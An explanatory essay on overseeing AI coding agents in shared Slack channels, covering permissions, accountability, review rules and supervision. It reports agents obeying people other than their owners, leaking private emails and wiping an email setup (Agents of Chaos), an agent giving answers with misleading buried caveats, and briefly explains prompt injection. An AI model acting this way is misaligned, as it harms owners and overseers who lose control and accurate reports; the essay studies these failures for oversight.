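For *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents carry out research projects while talking in a real Slack workspace. This produced 15 channels and about 3,000 messages, with links to code repositories and documents. People wrote about 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%. The researchers then gave agents 140 tasks, some of which involved finding a fact or summarising a colleague's work. Others involved inferring something from people's behaviour, such as who was taking credit for someone else's work.

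The 48 abstention tasks are the most relevant to oversight. In each, the agent receives a request it can't truthfully fulfil, for instance because the team never ran the experiment in question or because the request rests on a false assumption. To pass, the agent must recognise the problem and identify the reason. One question is which condition Jordan recommended dropping from an experiment, but it was Nancy who made that recommendation. In the attempt the researchers reproduce, the agent named the condition and didn't notice that the question had the wrong person.

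| Who did the tasks | Abstention tasks | Average over all four kinds of task |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Three researchers, who could use AI tools | 90% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity | 90.3% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 71.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 54.2% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 20.8% | 41.7% |

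The best agent matched the researchers on abstention, and Anthropic's Opus models improved from 21% to 75% within a few versions, so this weakness may not be permanent. A team using one of the other agents still has reason to worry. On a quarter of the abstention tasks, GPT-6 Astra gave a specific answer first and mentioned only at the end that it rested on a different premise. Someone skimming the thread on a phone might read only the first line and miss that caveat.

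Some of the other errors would be dangerous in a coding task. In one case, an early message said that the current version of a tool lacked an option and pointed to an older project that had it. Later messages in the same channel reported that the team had added the option to the current version. The agent retrieved the later messages but still answered from the early one. So even if Claude Tag had no 50-message limit, an agent might read the billing warning and fail to act on it. Agents also mistook plans for finished work. An agent that reads "we should move billing off the flag this week" might conclude that someone has already moved it.

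SlackBench provides limited evidence about oversight because its agents answered questions and did not change any code, and its messages came from small academic projects. Li, Mao and colleagues also didn't test whether an agent would ask the team a question of its own.

### When is asking worth the wait?

An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so the sensible choice depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the guess is wrong. If it is wrong, review catches the mistake with probability *d*, and someone spends *r* hours on rework. Otherwise the mistake gets merged and does harm worth *h* hours. If *w* is the cost of waiting for an answer, the agent should ask when

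*w* < *p* × [*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *h*]

Suri, Mathur and colleagues propose a more formal method for deciding what an agent should ask and when it should stop in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*. They separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the model's own predictions. The simpler version above is enough to show which factors affect the decision.

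Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrong about the discount flag, review catches 80% of such mistakes, rework takes 2 hours, and a merged mistake takes 40 hours of correcting invoices and apologizing. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40), or 1.92 hours. If review catches 95% of the mistakes, asking is worth only 0.78 hours.

An agent therefore has more reason to guess when replies are slow. In both cases, a ten-minute wait is worthwhile, but one that sets the work back three hours is not. A slow reply can set the work back by much less than the time it takes to arrive, though. If the deadline is Friday and the agent asks on Tuesday afternoon, waiting until Wednesday morning for a reply may cause almost no delay, especially if the agent can work on another part of the task.

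A team that trusts its reviewers too much is also more likely to let the agent guess when it should ask. Suppose the team would lose 1.5 hours by waiting for an answer. If it believes its reviewers catch 95% of mistakes, it will let the agent guess. If they actually catch 80%, the team loses an average of 0.42 hours more per guess than it would by asking. It is unlikely to notice, because 24 guesses out of 25 lead to some rework at worst, while the other one sets it back 40 hours.

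The formula assumes that the answer removes all the risk. If the product manager's answer removes only half of it, because nobody has told them about billing, asking is worth 0.96 hours instead of 1.92. It may be better to search the code first. If a few minutes of searching cut the chance of a wrong guess from 20% to 5%, asking about the remaining risk would be worth about half an hour.

Stopping to ask also delays the product manager who wants the flag gone by Friday, while a wrong guess mostly harms the finance team and the customers. A requester may therefore be happy with a guess that isn't worth the risk to the company.

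## Who may direct an agent in a shared channel?

In a shared channel, people other than the product manager can also take such a risk. Any of the dozen people following the discount thread might tell the agent to go ahead, wait or do something else. The makers of a chat agent therefore have to decide whose messages it obeys and whose access rights it uses, since those rights determine what it can reach.

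### The requester's rights or the channel's

Claude Code in Slack, which Anthropic offered before Claude Tag, works with the requester's rights. When the product manager asks it to remove the flag, it uses the product manager's Claude account and GitHub connection. It can open the shop's repository only if that connection can. Any pull request it creates appears under the product manager's name, according to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*.

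With Claude Tag's agent identity, an administrator attaches repositories and connectors (links to outside tools, such as a data warehouse) to the channel, and everyone there can use them through the agent, whatever their own permissions. The agent's sandbox holds no passwords or keys. When the agent needs the data warehouse, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the request against the administrator's rules and adds the key before forwarding it.

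Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. Agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. Several people may also steer the same agent. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, no one person's permissions would always be the right ones.

The argument about absent requesters is convincing for standing instructions, which may stay in force after their author has left the company. It is weaker for the discount flag, since the product manager is around all week. The argument about groups shows that one person's rights fit a group badly, but it doesn't follow that everyone in the group should have the same rights. An administrator can avoid most of the problem by giving the channel only the access its least-privileged member has. Anthropic mentions this option, but also reports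 that the teams that get the most from the agent give it generous access from the start.

When an agent has broad access, a channel member who can't open a repository can ask the agent to read it for them. Anthropic calls this "unusual" but considers it necessary for agents that serve whole teams. *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), by Tenable, a security company that works with Anthropic, explains that administrators who add someone to a channel are now also deciding what that person can access, because the new member can have the agent use anything attached to it. In most workspaces, anyone can join a public channel without an invitation. Some connectors also run on the login of the administrator who set them up, so a Google Drive connector might open any file that administrator can.

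The arrangement also limits people with broad access. In a channel that has access to only one repository, an engineer with access to every repository can't use the agent to reach the others.

### What administrators can restrict

By default, people can tag the agent in a channel without a Claude account, though administrators can restrict this. Each private channel has its own agent identity, so the agent in the legal team's channel can't read code unless someone grants it access there. Public channels share one identity across the workspace. The agent stays off in any channel that includes an outside guest unless an administrator turns it on.

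On the Enterprise plan, Anthropic also lets administrators limit the agent to people in certain roles. If anyone else replies in a running thread, the agent receives the message marked as coming from someone who can't use Claude Tag. It can read the message as context but does not act on it. Administrators can't use the role restriction to let one member of a channel only ask about the code while another can change it.

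Claude Tag also has a permission checker, software that reviews each action and can stop it. Administrators approve routine actions in advance, so the requester doesn't see a prompt for each one.

If an agent's task goes wrong, an administrator will want to know who requested it. In June, Anthropic announced that administrators could view a log of everything the agent had done and who had requested each task. But Anthropic now states in its documentation that there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked". Administrators can follow the link from a pull request back to its Slack thread, or look for the agent's account in the logs of each connected tool. Enterprise customers can also get full transcripts if they have turned on the interface that provides them.

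Even when the agent names the person it is acting for, it may name the wrong one. Anthropic has the agent add a line to its posts in other channels naming the person it posted for. If the request came from a thread, that is whoever addressed the agent last. So if the first engineer added a small correction to the product manager's request, the discount announcement could name the engineer instead of the product manager.

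### What has changed since June

When Anthropic launched Claude Tag, it planned to add a check that would let the agent act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it. A member who can't open a repository could then no longer read it through the agent. Anthropic doesn't seem to have released this check, since its current documentation still says that what the agent can do "never changes based on who asked". Tenable describes the check as optional, so many channels might not use it even if it is released.

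Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes an August update that lets the agent consider a channel's messages together when deciding whether to speak up. In the example, one engineer posts a theory about a bug and another posts evidence for it. Neither tags the agent or asks for anything, but it opens a thread and starts investigating. People can therefore set the agent to work without meaning to, though any member can turn off these automatic responses for the channel.

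On 24 September, Anthropic restored the agent's ability to act with the requester's permissions for some tasks, according to *Claude Tag*, a page of notes on a personal website. If a request in a channel needs the requester's calendar or private documents, the agent asks that person for permission to use their connectors. It then works with their permissions, and the connected tools record the work under their name. Other people's requests and scheduled work cannot use those connectors.

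In June, Anthropic argued that a shared channel could never become "a side door into someone's private documents" because it held no personal credentials. Shared channels now sometimes hold them, and the protection comes from the permission prompt and a review of what the agent posts. The requester can choose to approve every result. Otherwise, software looks for sensitive content, but Anthropic calls this check "a screen, not a guarantee". Administrators can block individual connectors, but no setting turns the feature off for a whole organisation.

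The September rules protect the requester from colleagues who might hijack the task, but they make it harder for colleagues to help. Only the requester can open the detailed record of the work or see the button that stops it. A colleague who notices a mistake can reply in the thread, but the agent treats the reply as information rather than an instruction.

### GitHub checks who is asking

GitHub separates the question of whose identity the agent uses from the question of who may direct it. In a shared thread, the agent works under its own app identity, much like Claude Tag, but only people with write access can start or steer it. If a task involves several repositories (the limit is 11), they need write access to all of them. Slack guests and outside collaborators can't start or steer a task at all.

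GitHub (2026) gave a looser rule in its August announcement, writing that anyone could join the agent's channel, "redirect the approach, or stop the session". It added that existing permissions still applied, so the stricter rule in the documentation probably holds.

| | Claude Tag with the channel's tools | Claude Tag with the requester's own tools | GitHub's agent in a shared thread |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
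| Who can start a task | Anyone in the channel, by default | The person whose tools they are | People with write access to every selected repository |
| Who can steer it | Anyone in the channel, by default | The requester | People with that same write access |
| How the agent should treat other people's replies | As possible instructions | As information | As context |
| Whose name goes on the work | The agent's | The requester's | The agent's |

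Under GitHub's rule, a product manager without write access could not start the removal of the discount flag. The first engineer could start it, and could already make the same change by hand. But many teams give all their engineers write access, so the rule wouldn't distinguish the first engineer from the person who maintains billing. The rule also requires access only to the repositories that the agent will work in. If the billing job is in a different repository, the task can break it without involving anyone who has write access there.

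GitHub's agent also takes input from more people in Slack than on GitHub, where it ignores comments from people without write permission, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. The agent is the same in both places, so the difference is between chat and another way of assigning work. The difference isn't clearly bad, because a finance analyst who can't edit code may be the only person in the thread who knows about the old invoices.

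### Why context can act as an instruction

Suppose that analyst writes, "billing stopped using that flag in March". A sensible agent would take this claim into account. If the analyst is wrong, the agent may delete code that the nightly job needs. The analyst has then changed the agent's work as much as an engineer with write access could have, without giving an order. An agent that ignored everyone without write access would avoid this mistake, but it would also ignore the same analyst saying that billing still needs the flag.

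The agent has to judge how much to believe each message, and permission rules can't do that for it. A language model receives the request, the replies and the contents of files as text. Software can label each piece with its author, but the model may still follow a sentence it should have treated only as information. People exploit this in prompt injection by planting text that looks like instructions in something an agent will read.

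Some protections are firmer than others, judging by Anthropic's wording. A colleague's message "can't use your connectors", but the agent is only "designed not to" let the message redirect the task. On a smaller point, when someone edits a message, the agent gets a note showing the old and new wording, according to the current documentation. But an edit doesn't count as a new request, so it is unclear how much the note should affect work already in progress.

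Researchers have proposed ways to make such rules explicit. In *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for agents with many users, a policy decides whether a given person may have a given piece of information, and nothing anyone writes to the agent can change that decision. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) also covers conflicting orders. It gives each user an authority level and a weight, and the agent looks for the action that best serves everyone's weighted interests. However, the agent may not satisfy one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority.

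Someone still has to supply the levels and weights. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of this research, found working systems that tie a person's authority to their identity. It lists conflicts between several people in charge as a problem for future work, perhaps using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences.

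### Agents that obeyed the wrong people

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when people without authority give them orders. For two weeks in February, they ran six agents that could use email, store files, run commands and talk on Discord, a chat program similar to Slack. Four used the Kimi K2.5 model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

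In one of the case studies, non-owners asked agents to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests, even those that served no purpose for the owner. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most unrelated to that person. The agents refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one for their configuration files.

Another case shows that confirmation can fail as a safeguard when an agent asks the wrong person. A non-owner wanted an agent to delete an email, but the agent had no tool for that. It proposed wiping its whole email setup instead, and checked twice with the non-owner before going ahead. Its owner had to reinstall the email software, and the message was still on the server.

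Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures could happen and did not estimate their frequency. They encouraged participants to break the agents, which were early prototypes. They also let several people use the agents at once, although OpenClaw, the software behind the agents, comes with a warning that it isn't meant for that. Newer models have since come out, and nobody in the study asked the agents to change a team's code. The results therefore can't show how often a coding agent in a company's Slack would obey the wrong person.

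The study counts it as a failure when an agent obeys someone other than its owner, but Claude Tag is supposed to obey anyone in the channel. This openness is less dangerous when an administrator has limited what Claude Tag can reach from the channel. The study is more relevant where Claude Tag must treat people differently, such as when a colleague replies to a task that uses the requester's own connectors.

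### Whose word counts on the discount flag?

No one in the discount thread should decide everything. The product manager can decide whether the shop still wants the discount, and an engineer on the checkout team can decide how to remove it. Whoever maintains the billing job, who may not be in the channel, should decide whether billing can do without the flag. A single ranking of people by authority would give at least one of these decisions to the wrong person.

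Suppose the second engineer had written "hold off, I think something still reads this" instead of posting an emoji, and the product manager had replied "we need it gone by Friday". By default, Claude Tag lets both steer the agent, and Anthropic's account of steering doesn't give the requester priority. The notes in *Claude Tag* describe an agent that distinguishes the person who started a conversation from people who join later, and waits when people disagree. But the page's references include an interview with the agent about its own abilities, so the notes are weak evidence of what it would do. They also mention users who worried that coworkers could derail a task already under way.

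GitHub's agent would treat the engineer's message as steering, while a product manager without write access could only add context. That rule gives the better result here, but it would give the worse one if the engineer were in a hurry and the product manager had the doubts.

An objection should probably carry more weight than an order to continue, even when it comes from someone junior, because a needless pause would usually do less harm than a wrong deletion. Claude Tag's Stop button partly reflects this. For ordinary work in a channel, members other than the requester can press it, and the agent posts the name of whoever did. But if the product manager mentions the agent in the thread again, it can resume the task even if nobody has answered the engineer.

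The agent has each speaker's name and can look people up in Slack. The repository's history would show who last changed the billing job, and GitHub records who has write access. Slack's login gives some assurance that the message came from the product manager's account, but it doesn't establish what the product manager may decide. The agent also wouldn't learn from any of these records that the product manager promised finance yesterday to keep the discount until the end of the month, or that the engineer who wrote the billing job moved to another team in the spring.

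## Who is responsible for a change that the agent makes?

Suppose the agent deletes the discount flag on Wednesday, someone approves the pull request, and that night the billing job charges several hundred customers the wrong amount. The product manager asked for the change but has never read the billing code. The agent made the change but can't be held accountable by the customers or the company. The person who approved it may have assumed that the people in the thread had already thought about billing.

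### Four roles

When a programmer writes a change by hand, they usually fill four roles. They ask for the change, or at least agree to make it. They understand it, because it is hard to write code without learning something about what it affects. They approve it by judging it ready before they show it to anyone. They also answer for its effects, since colleagues know whom to call if it breaks something. Code review adds a second person to approve the change, but the author still has to think it is right.

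In the discount thread, these roles belong to different people.

| Role | If an engineer removes the flag by hand | If the agent removes it from the thread |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Asking for the change | The engineer, after talking to the product manager | The product manager, encouraged by the first engineer |
| Understanding it | The engineer, who has to trace where the code uses the flag | The agent, in part, and whoever maintains billing, who may not be in the channel |
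| Approving it | The engineer, then a reviewer | Whoever picks up the pull request |
| Answering for its effects | The engineer | Nobody in particular, though someone in finance will have to correct the invoices |

The agent may well trace the flag through the code more thoroughly than a busy engineer would, but people learn from this only by reading the agent's findings, and nobody in the thread is required to read them.

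Most of this separation comes from using a coding agent at all and would also happen if someone assigned the agent a ticket. Chat adds a dozen people who have seen the request, and each can reasonably assume that someone else is looking after it.

### When somebody else could act

The bystander effect is people's tendency to act less often when others could act instead. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané began to study it after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. In their best-known experiment, each participant sat alone in a room and heard over an intercom what seemed to be another person having a seizure. According to *Diffusion of Responsibility*, a page of notes on a personal website, 85% of participants helped when they thought nobody else was listening, 62% when they thought one other person was, and 31% when they thought four others were.

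*Electronic Helping Behavior* (Blair, Thompson and Wuensch, 2005) describes two reasons people may not act when others are present. In diffusion of responsibility, each person feels less obliged to act because others share the obligation. In pluralistic ignorance, people see that nobody else is reacting and conclude that nothing is wrong. Both could occur in the discount thread. The second engineer may expect someone closer to billing to speak up, and everyone else may take the lack of objections as a sign that the change is safe.

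An email request is closer to office work than a seizure is. In 2002, Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam posed as a student and emailed 240 people at the Technion, an Israeli university, to ask whether it had a biology faculty. Some recipients saw only their own name in the address line, while others saw four other names as well. The blog Hashout (2007) reports that 64% of the people contacted alone replied, compared with about half of those contacted in a group. People contacted alone were also twice as likely to be "very helpful".

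Blair and colleagues emailed 400 graduate students to ask for the web address of their university's library. Each email appeared to go to 1, 2, 15 or 50 people. When it appeared to go to one or two people, 36% of students replied, compared with 14% when it appeared to go to 15 or 50. The reply rate was almost the same for one recipient as for two, and no lower for 50 than for 15. The study didn't test group sizes between 2 and 15, so it is unclear where the drop begins, but people may already be less likely to reply in a chat channel of a dozen.

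The effect doesn't always appear. In an earlier study that Blair and colleagues summarise, students received a survey request, and the number of other people who seemed to have received it made no difference. The researchers suspected that people assume any survey goes to many people, even if they see only their own name.

Of the studies that Blair and colleagues describe, the one closest to a Slack channel took place in online chat rooms. A researcher visited 400 rooms over 30 days and asked how to look up someone's profile. Help took longer to arrive when more people were present, but this relationship almost vanished when the researcher asked one person by name. The study did not assign people to rooms at random, so other differences between the rooms may explain part of the result. The people in the rooms were also strangers, and colleagues who know each other would presumably answer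 more often.

### When is a group worse than one person?

These percentages describe individuals, but someone who needs help mostly cares whether anyone responds. If five bystanders each had a 31% chance of helping, and decided independently, at least one would help 84% of the time, about the same as the 85% for one person alone. A student who emailed 15 people, each with a 14% chance of replying, would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one answer. So the bystander effect alone does not show that a group is worse at checking code than one reviewer, because that depends on how much each person's effort falls.

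In an example with invented numbers, one team assigns each change to a single reviewer, who acts on 90% of changes and misses the other 10%. Another team shows each change to eight people, each of whom acts on 10% of changes. If the eight decide independently, the chance that all of them miss a change is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

The two teams do almost the same amount of work. Each change gets an average of 0.9 readings from the single reviewer and 0.8 from the group. The group misses so many more because it reads some changes two or three times and others not at all. To miss only 10%, each of the eight would have to read 25% of the changes. That is an average of two readings per change, more than twice the single reviewer's work.

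Real colleagues don't decide independently which changes to review. If they all skip changes that the agent describes as routine, together they will miss more than 43% of changes. If they first check whether someone has already reviewed a change, they will miss fewer, but they will still miss 20% even if no two of them review the same change.

The illustration also assumes that any of the eight would notice the problem if they read the change. Anyone at the Technion could confirm that it had a biology faculty, but perhaps only one person in the channel knows what the billing job reads. If that person reads 10% of changes, the chance that someone catches the problem is not much higher than 10%.

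### Meta's experiment with named reviewers

Meta, which owns Facebook, has tested whether naming a reviewer helps. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers there must choose at least one reviewer or team for each change. Some chose only a team, perhaps because any member would have been suitable, or because they were changing another team's code and didn't know whom to ask. The researchers suspected that each team member was thinking "someone else will probably review this".

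In spring 2023, researchers divided about 12,500 code authors into two equal groups. When an author in one group chose only a team to review a change, software also assigned one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest. The software made no such assignment for the other group.

Changes in the second group spent 11.6% less time in review. This includes time spent waiting for a reviewer, but not time the author spends reworking the change. To check whether the newly assigned reviewers rushed, the researchers also measured how long reviewers looked at each change and found no significant difference. One developer worried that these assignments would take time away from other reviews, so the researchers checked the changes that already had a named reviewer and found that they took no longer than before. Meta then adopted the method for every change that had only a team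 assigned.

The experiment is good evidence that naming someone speeds up review, since the researchers assigned authors to large groups at random. It is much weaker evidence about quality, because Rigby and colleagues did not report bug counts, and a person can look at a page for five minutes without understanding it. Meta also requires at least one reviewer to accept a change before it goes further, so when a team hesitated, the change waited. In a repository that requires no approval, a change that everyone leaves to someone else can be merged unread.

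The experiment used code written by people and a dedicated review tool, so it doesn't test agents or chat directly. Copying it for agents also poses a practical problem. The software's strongest predictor of who would review a change was how long each person had spent reading the same author's earlier work. How many of the changed files a person had worked on counted for only about 5% of the prediction. If one agent writes most of a team's code, everyone has spent time reading its work. For the discount flag, such software could easily pick someone who reviews many of the agent's changes but has never opened the billing code.

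### May the person who asked also approve?

GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, according to its *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. It extends this rule to the person who asks its own agent to do the work. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this keeps the review independent. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says instead that the requester's approval "won't count toward the required number", but under either description another person has to approve.

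The rule works only if the repository requires approvals, and administrators can merge without approval. In a shared Slack thread, where several people may have directed the agent, GitHub's default of requiring one extra approval offers similar protection, because someone else must approve the change even if the requester does.

Anthropic's *How GitHub prompts work* tells users that Claude can respond to review comments until a pull request is ready, and then "You approve and merge". The author of a Claude Tag pull request is the Claude GitHub App, so GitHub's ban on approving one's own work does not apply to the person who requested the change. GitHub states its extra rule about requesters only for its own agent. An engineer with write access can therefore apparently ask Claude Tag for a change and then give the only approval the repository requires. If the engineer had written the code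 by hand, a colleague would have had to approve it.

| Who or what writes the code | Author of the pull request | Can the requester give the required approval? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| An engineer, by hand | The engineer | No |
| Claude Code in Slack, the earlier product | The requester | No, because the requester is the author |
| GitHub's agent, when a person assigns it an issue | The agent | No, under GitHub's extra rule |
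| Claude Tag | The Claude GitHub App | Apparently yes, with write access |

When Anthropic gave the agent its own identity, it also removed a check that GitHub's ordinary rule provided for Claude Code in Slack. Nothing in the documentation suggests that this was a goal.

Letting requesters approve the agent's changes has some merit, because they see the code fresh and know best what they wanted. However, they also bring to the review any mistaken beliefs they had when they wrote the request. Someone who wrongly thinks nothing else uses a flag will confirm that it is gone and approve the change.

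A team can prevent this by requiring two approvals. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) lists other settings that may not help here. One requires approval from someone other than whoever last updated the code, but the agent made the last update, so the requester can still approve the change. Another requires approval from the code owners, the people listed in the repository as responsible for particular files. If the agent edits only the checkout files, the owners of the billing job don't have to approve the change, even though it breaks their code.

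The agent may also be able to merge. Anthropic warns that Claude can lose track of an instruction to leave merging to the user, so only a repository rule that restricts who can merge will enforce it. However, according to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*, Claude can't approve a deployment or an automated job that is waiting for permission, and no administrator can change this.

Since September, the approver does not have to be a person either. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting that lets its AI reviewer's approvals count towards the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If a team requires one approval and turns the setting on for all files, a product manager could ask for a change that one AI system writes and another approves, and nobody would have to read the code, even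 if a person merges it.

### What recent studies record

Researchers in 2026 have mostly concluded that people remain responsible for what agents do, but they have found much less evidence about which people are responsible or what those people checked.

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructs the history of 29,585 pull requests made with five AI coding tools. It distinguishes endorsement (clear acceptance of a particular change) from accountability (responsibility for the code after it is merged). A team can be accountable for code that nobody clearly endorsed, for example when the repository's rules allow it to merge automatically.

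Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests for three of the five tools (Cursor, Devin and Copilot). But automated accounts carried out only 54 (0.24%) of the merges across all five. A person had reviewed the change first in 33 of those cases. The other 21 had no recorded review, and it's unclear from the logs whether a person had set up the automatic merge or an agent had acted alone.

In the data, a person's account nearly always performed the merge, but this doesn't prove that people were in control, because the data don't show what that person knew. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second "Looks good to me" and a careful review look the same in the records. Most of the pull requests also date from the middle of 2025, before GitHub's AI reviewer could give an approval that counts.

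Farrag and Saber compared the instructions for four coding agents with the terms of service of seven companies, noting what each required at nine points between assigning a task and releasing the code. Most of the companies' terms made users responsible for checking what the AI produced, but the researchers found no record at any of the nine points that would show whether anyone had done so.

Cursor's documents were especially hard to reconcile. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, yet it also sells a product that can assess a pull request's risk and approve it. On an ordinary reading of the contract, the user would still be responsible for a change approved this way, even if they had set the risk limit months earlier. Farrag and Saber connect such arrangements to the "moral crumple zone", a term for cases where the nearest person takes the blame for a system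 they had limited control over.

The "user" in these terms is usually an organisation. The contract may make the shop, rather than Cursor or GitHub, responsible for the wrong invoices, but it doesn't establish whether the product manager, the reviewer or the billing engineer should have prevented them.

Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's audit log, a record for administrators, shows that someone submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change. This gap matters less because the pull request's own history records the outcome, and Chung and Hassan used that history. Neither record shows what the reviewer considered. Claims that no record exists deserve some caution, because other readers tested eight of Farrag and Saber's more specific claims about missing documentation and refuted five. Farrag and Saber's study also covers what companies publish, which may differ from what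 teams do.

Practitioners also hold people responsible. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analysed the writings of four prominent programmers who adopted agents in 2025, then surveyed a wider group in 2026. The early adopters let agents draft specifications and suggest designs, but made the decisions about architecture themselves. Accountability was "firmly human", and the survey found this was still fundamentally true a year later, though agents had taken on much more of the work. The researchers call their study exploratory and don't claim that it represents developers in general.

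When a programmer works alone with an agent, "a human is accountable" is a complete answer, because only one human is involved. Peter Steinberger, one of the four, works this way. He can ask for a change, study it, accept it and deal with the consequences, so he holds all four roles even though the agent writes the code. In a channel of a dozen people, the same principle doesn't specify who is accountable.

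### Does a better record settle the matter?

Chat arguably makes responsibility clearer than it used to be. Before, the product manager might have asked for the flag's removal in a corridor, and the pull request would have carried only the engineer's name. Now the request and every reply have a name and a time on them. Anthropic says the agent's separate accounts give a "clean audit", because everything the agent does in a connected tool appears under an account that the security team recognises. A reviewer can also follow the link from a pull request to its Slack thread to see who wanted the change and why.

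This is an advantage over a corridor conversation and over the many tickets that give no reason for the work. The advantage is smaller over a good ticket, which also names an assignee.

Zenity, a security company, points out that logs in the connected tools show only "Claude", so an investigator who starts there still has to work out which employee was behind an action. Anthropic's own records may not identify the employee either, since the company no longer promises a log of every requester and the agent can name the wrong person.

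Even a perfect log would mainly help after something had gone wrong. It could show who asked for the change and who clicked "approve", but keeping a log doesn't give anyone the job of checking billing beforehand. In the chat rooms and at Meta, people responded faster when someone named them before the work was done. Knowing a log exists might make the product manager more careful, but the product manager isn't the person who understands billing.

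In Anthropic's *How bug-fix prompts work*, a user copies a bug report's thread into the channel of the team that owns the code, so that the team can watch the agent work. Someone could do the same for the discount flag in the billing team's channel, and the right person would then be much more likely to see the change coming. But the rest of the billing team would see it too, and unless someone tagged that person, each member could still leave it to the others.

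## Can people supervise an agent while it works in a thread?

If someone copies the discount request into the billing team's channel, the engineer who maintains the billing job can correct the agent before it finishes, but only if they notice what it is doing. Slack does little to draw their attention to it.

### What the channel sees

An "is thinking…" line at the bottom of the thread shows that Claude Tag has picked up a message. On a longer task, the agent first replies with a checklist, then edits that reply to tick off each stage. Slack doesn't notify anyone of edits, so Anthropic warns users that a thread can look frozen while the work continues. In Anthropic's sample thread, the agent reads 14 other threads between 9:02 and 9:06 without triggering a notification. If the agent gets stuck, it posts a new reply.

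An agent that works silently avoids the stream of messages that people disliked in earlier bots. But people who aren't checking on it hear from it only when it finishes or detects a problem, so they can't tell while it works whether it is deleting the right flag.

Someone who does look may not learn much. If the agent ticks off "Check where the flag is used", the tick doesn't show whether it searched the billing code. The full session record would, but it is on a separate page. Anthropic says the link to that page comes at the end of each delivery, so during a long first stretch of work people may have only the checklist. They can ask "how's it going?" in the thread, but the answer will be the agent's own account of its work.

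A correction has to be a new reply, and deleting the original message can make things worse. The first engineer might also ask the agent to remove some old billing code, then change their mind and delete the message. The agent would still have the instruction, but colleagues who opened the thread later would see no sign of it.

Administrators can't intervene in a running thread by changing the settings either, because a thread keeps the connections it had when it started. If an administrator disconnected the billing database from the channel, new threads would not have access to it, but a thread already running would keep its access until somebody stopped the task.

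### What it costs to look

Supervision in a thread therefore depends on someone choosing to look. As an invented example, suppose an agent works for four hours and is equally likely to go wrong at any moment. A person who checks every half hour would discover the mistake 15 minutes late on average. They would check seven times before the end, and if each check took five minutes, including the time to get back into their own work, they would spend 35 minutes on checking. A single check at the halfway point would take only five minutes, but a mistake would go unnoticed for an hour on average. Anyone running four agents has to make this choice for each of them.

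*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on automation which found that people monitor a system less closely when they are busy with something else. In the paper's own survey of 203 developers, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to follow changes across files, sessions or agents. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were also more likely to say they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. This correlation was weak (about 0.24), and a survey can't show whether one causes the other. The survey also didn't measure how long people take to return to their own work after checking on an agent.

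A dozen people in a channel could take turns checking on the agent. But Slack doesn't show who has read a thread, so nobody can tell whether a colleague has already checked.

### What developers do while an agent works

Three studies from 2026, including Wu and colleagues' survey, examined how developers supervise coding agents in general. None covered supervision in chat.

The earliest interviews took place in July and August 2025, when Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work, and most looked at its reasoning only when something prompted them to.

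The researchers suspect this was because participants gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly and needed only a glance. That explanation is not very reassuring for a chat agent that may run for hours. Some participants relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. Such a cue would be harder to use in Slack, where a thread can look frozen even when the agent is working normally.

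Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched developers at work. Each of the 19 participants spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own project, using their usual agent, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised it. The researchers started from a framework that Sheridan had developed for systems such as autopilots and industrial robots, and ended up with seven stages:

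- planning the work
- monitoring the agent
- waiting for it
- reviewing the result
- teaching, meaning telling the agent what to correct
- fixing things by hand
- updating the files that guide the agent in later tasks

Park and colleagues added a waiting stage to Sheridan's framework because participants insisted that waiting was different from monitoring. One participant planned the next task while waiting, and another said, "I just watch YouTube." The participants knew that researchers were observing them, so they may have watched their agents more than usual.

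The framework describes what supervisors do but doesn't test whether it works. Park and colleagues also applied it to 102 Reddit threads, in which some developers said that a good enough plan let them leave agents alone for days. Others used software to monitor their agents. One developer had built a relay between two agents, and the relay would freeze and alert its owner "if anything weird happens". Such an alert would address the main weakness of the silent checklist, if the software could recognise the problem.

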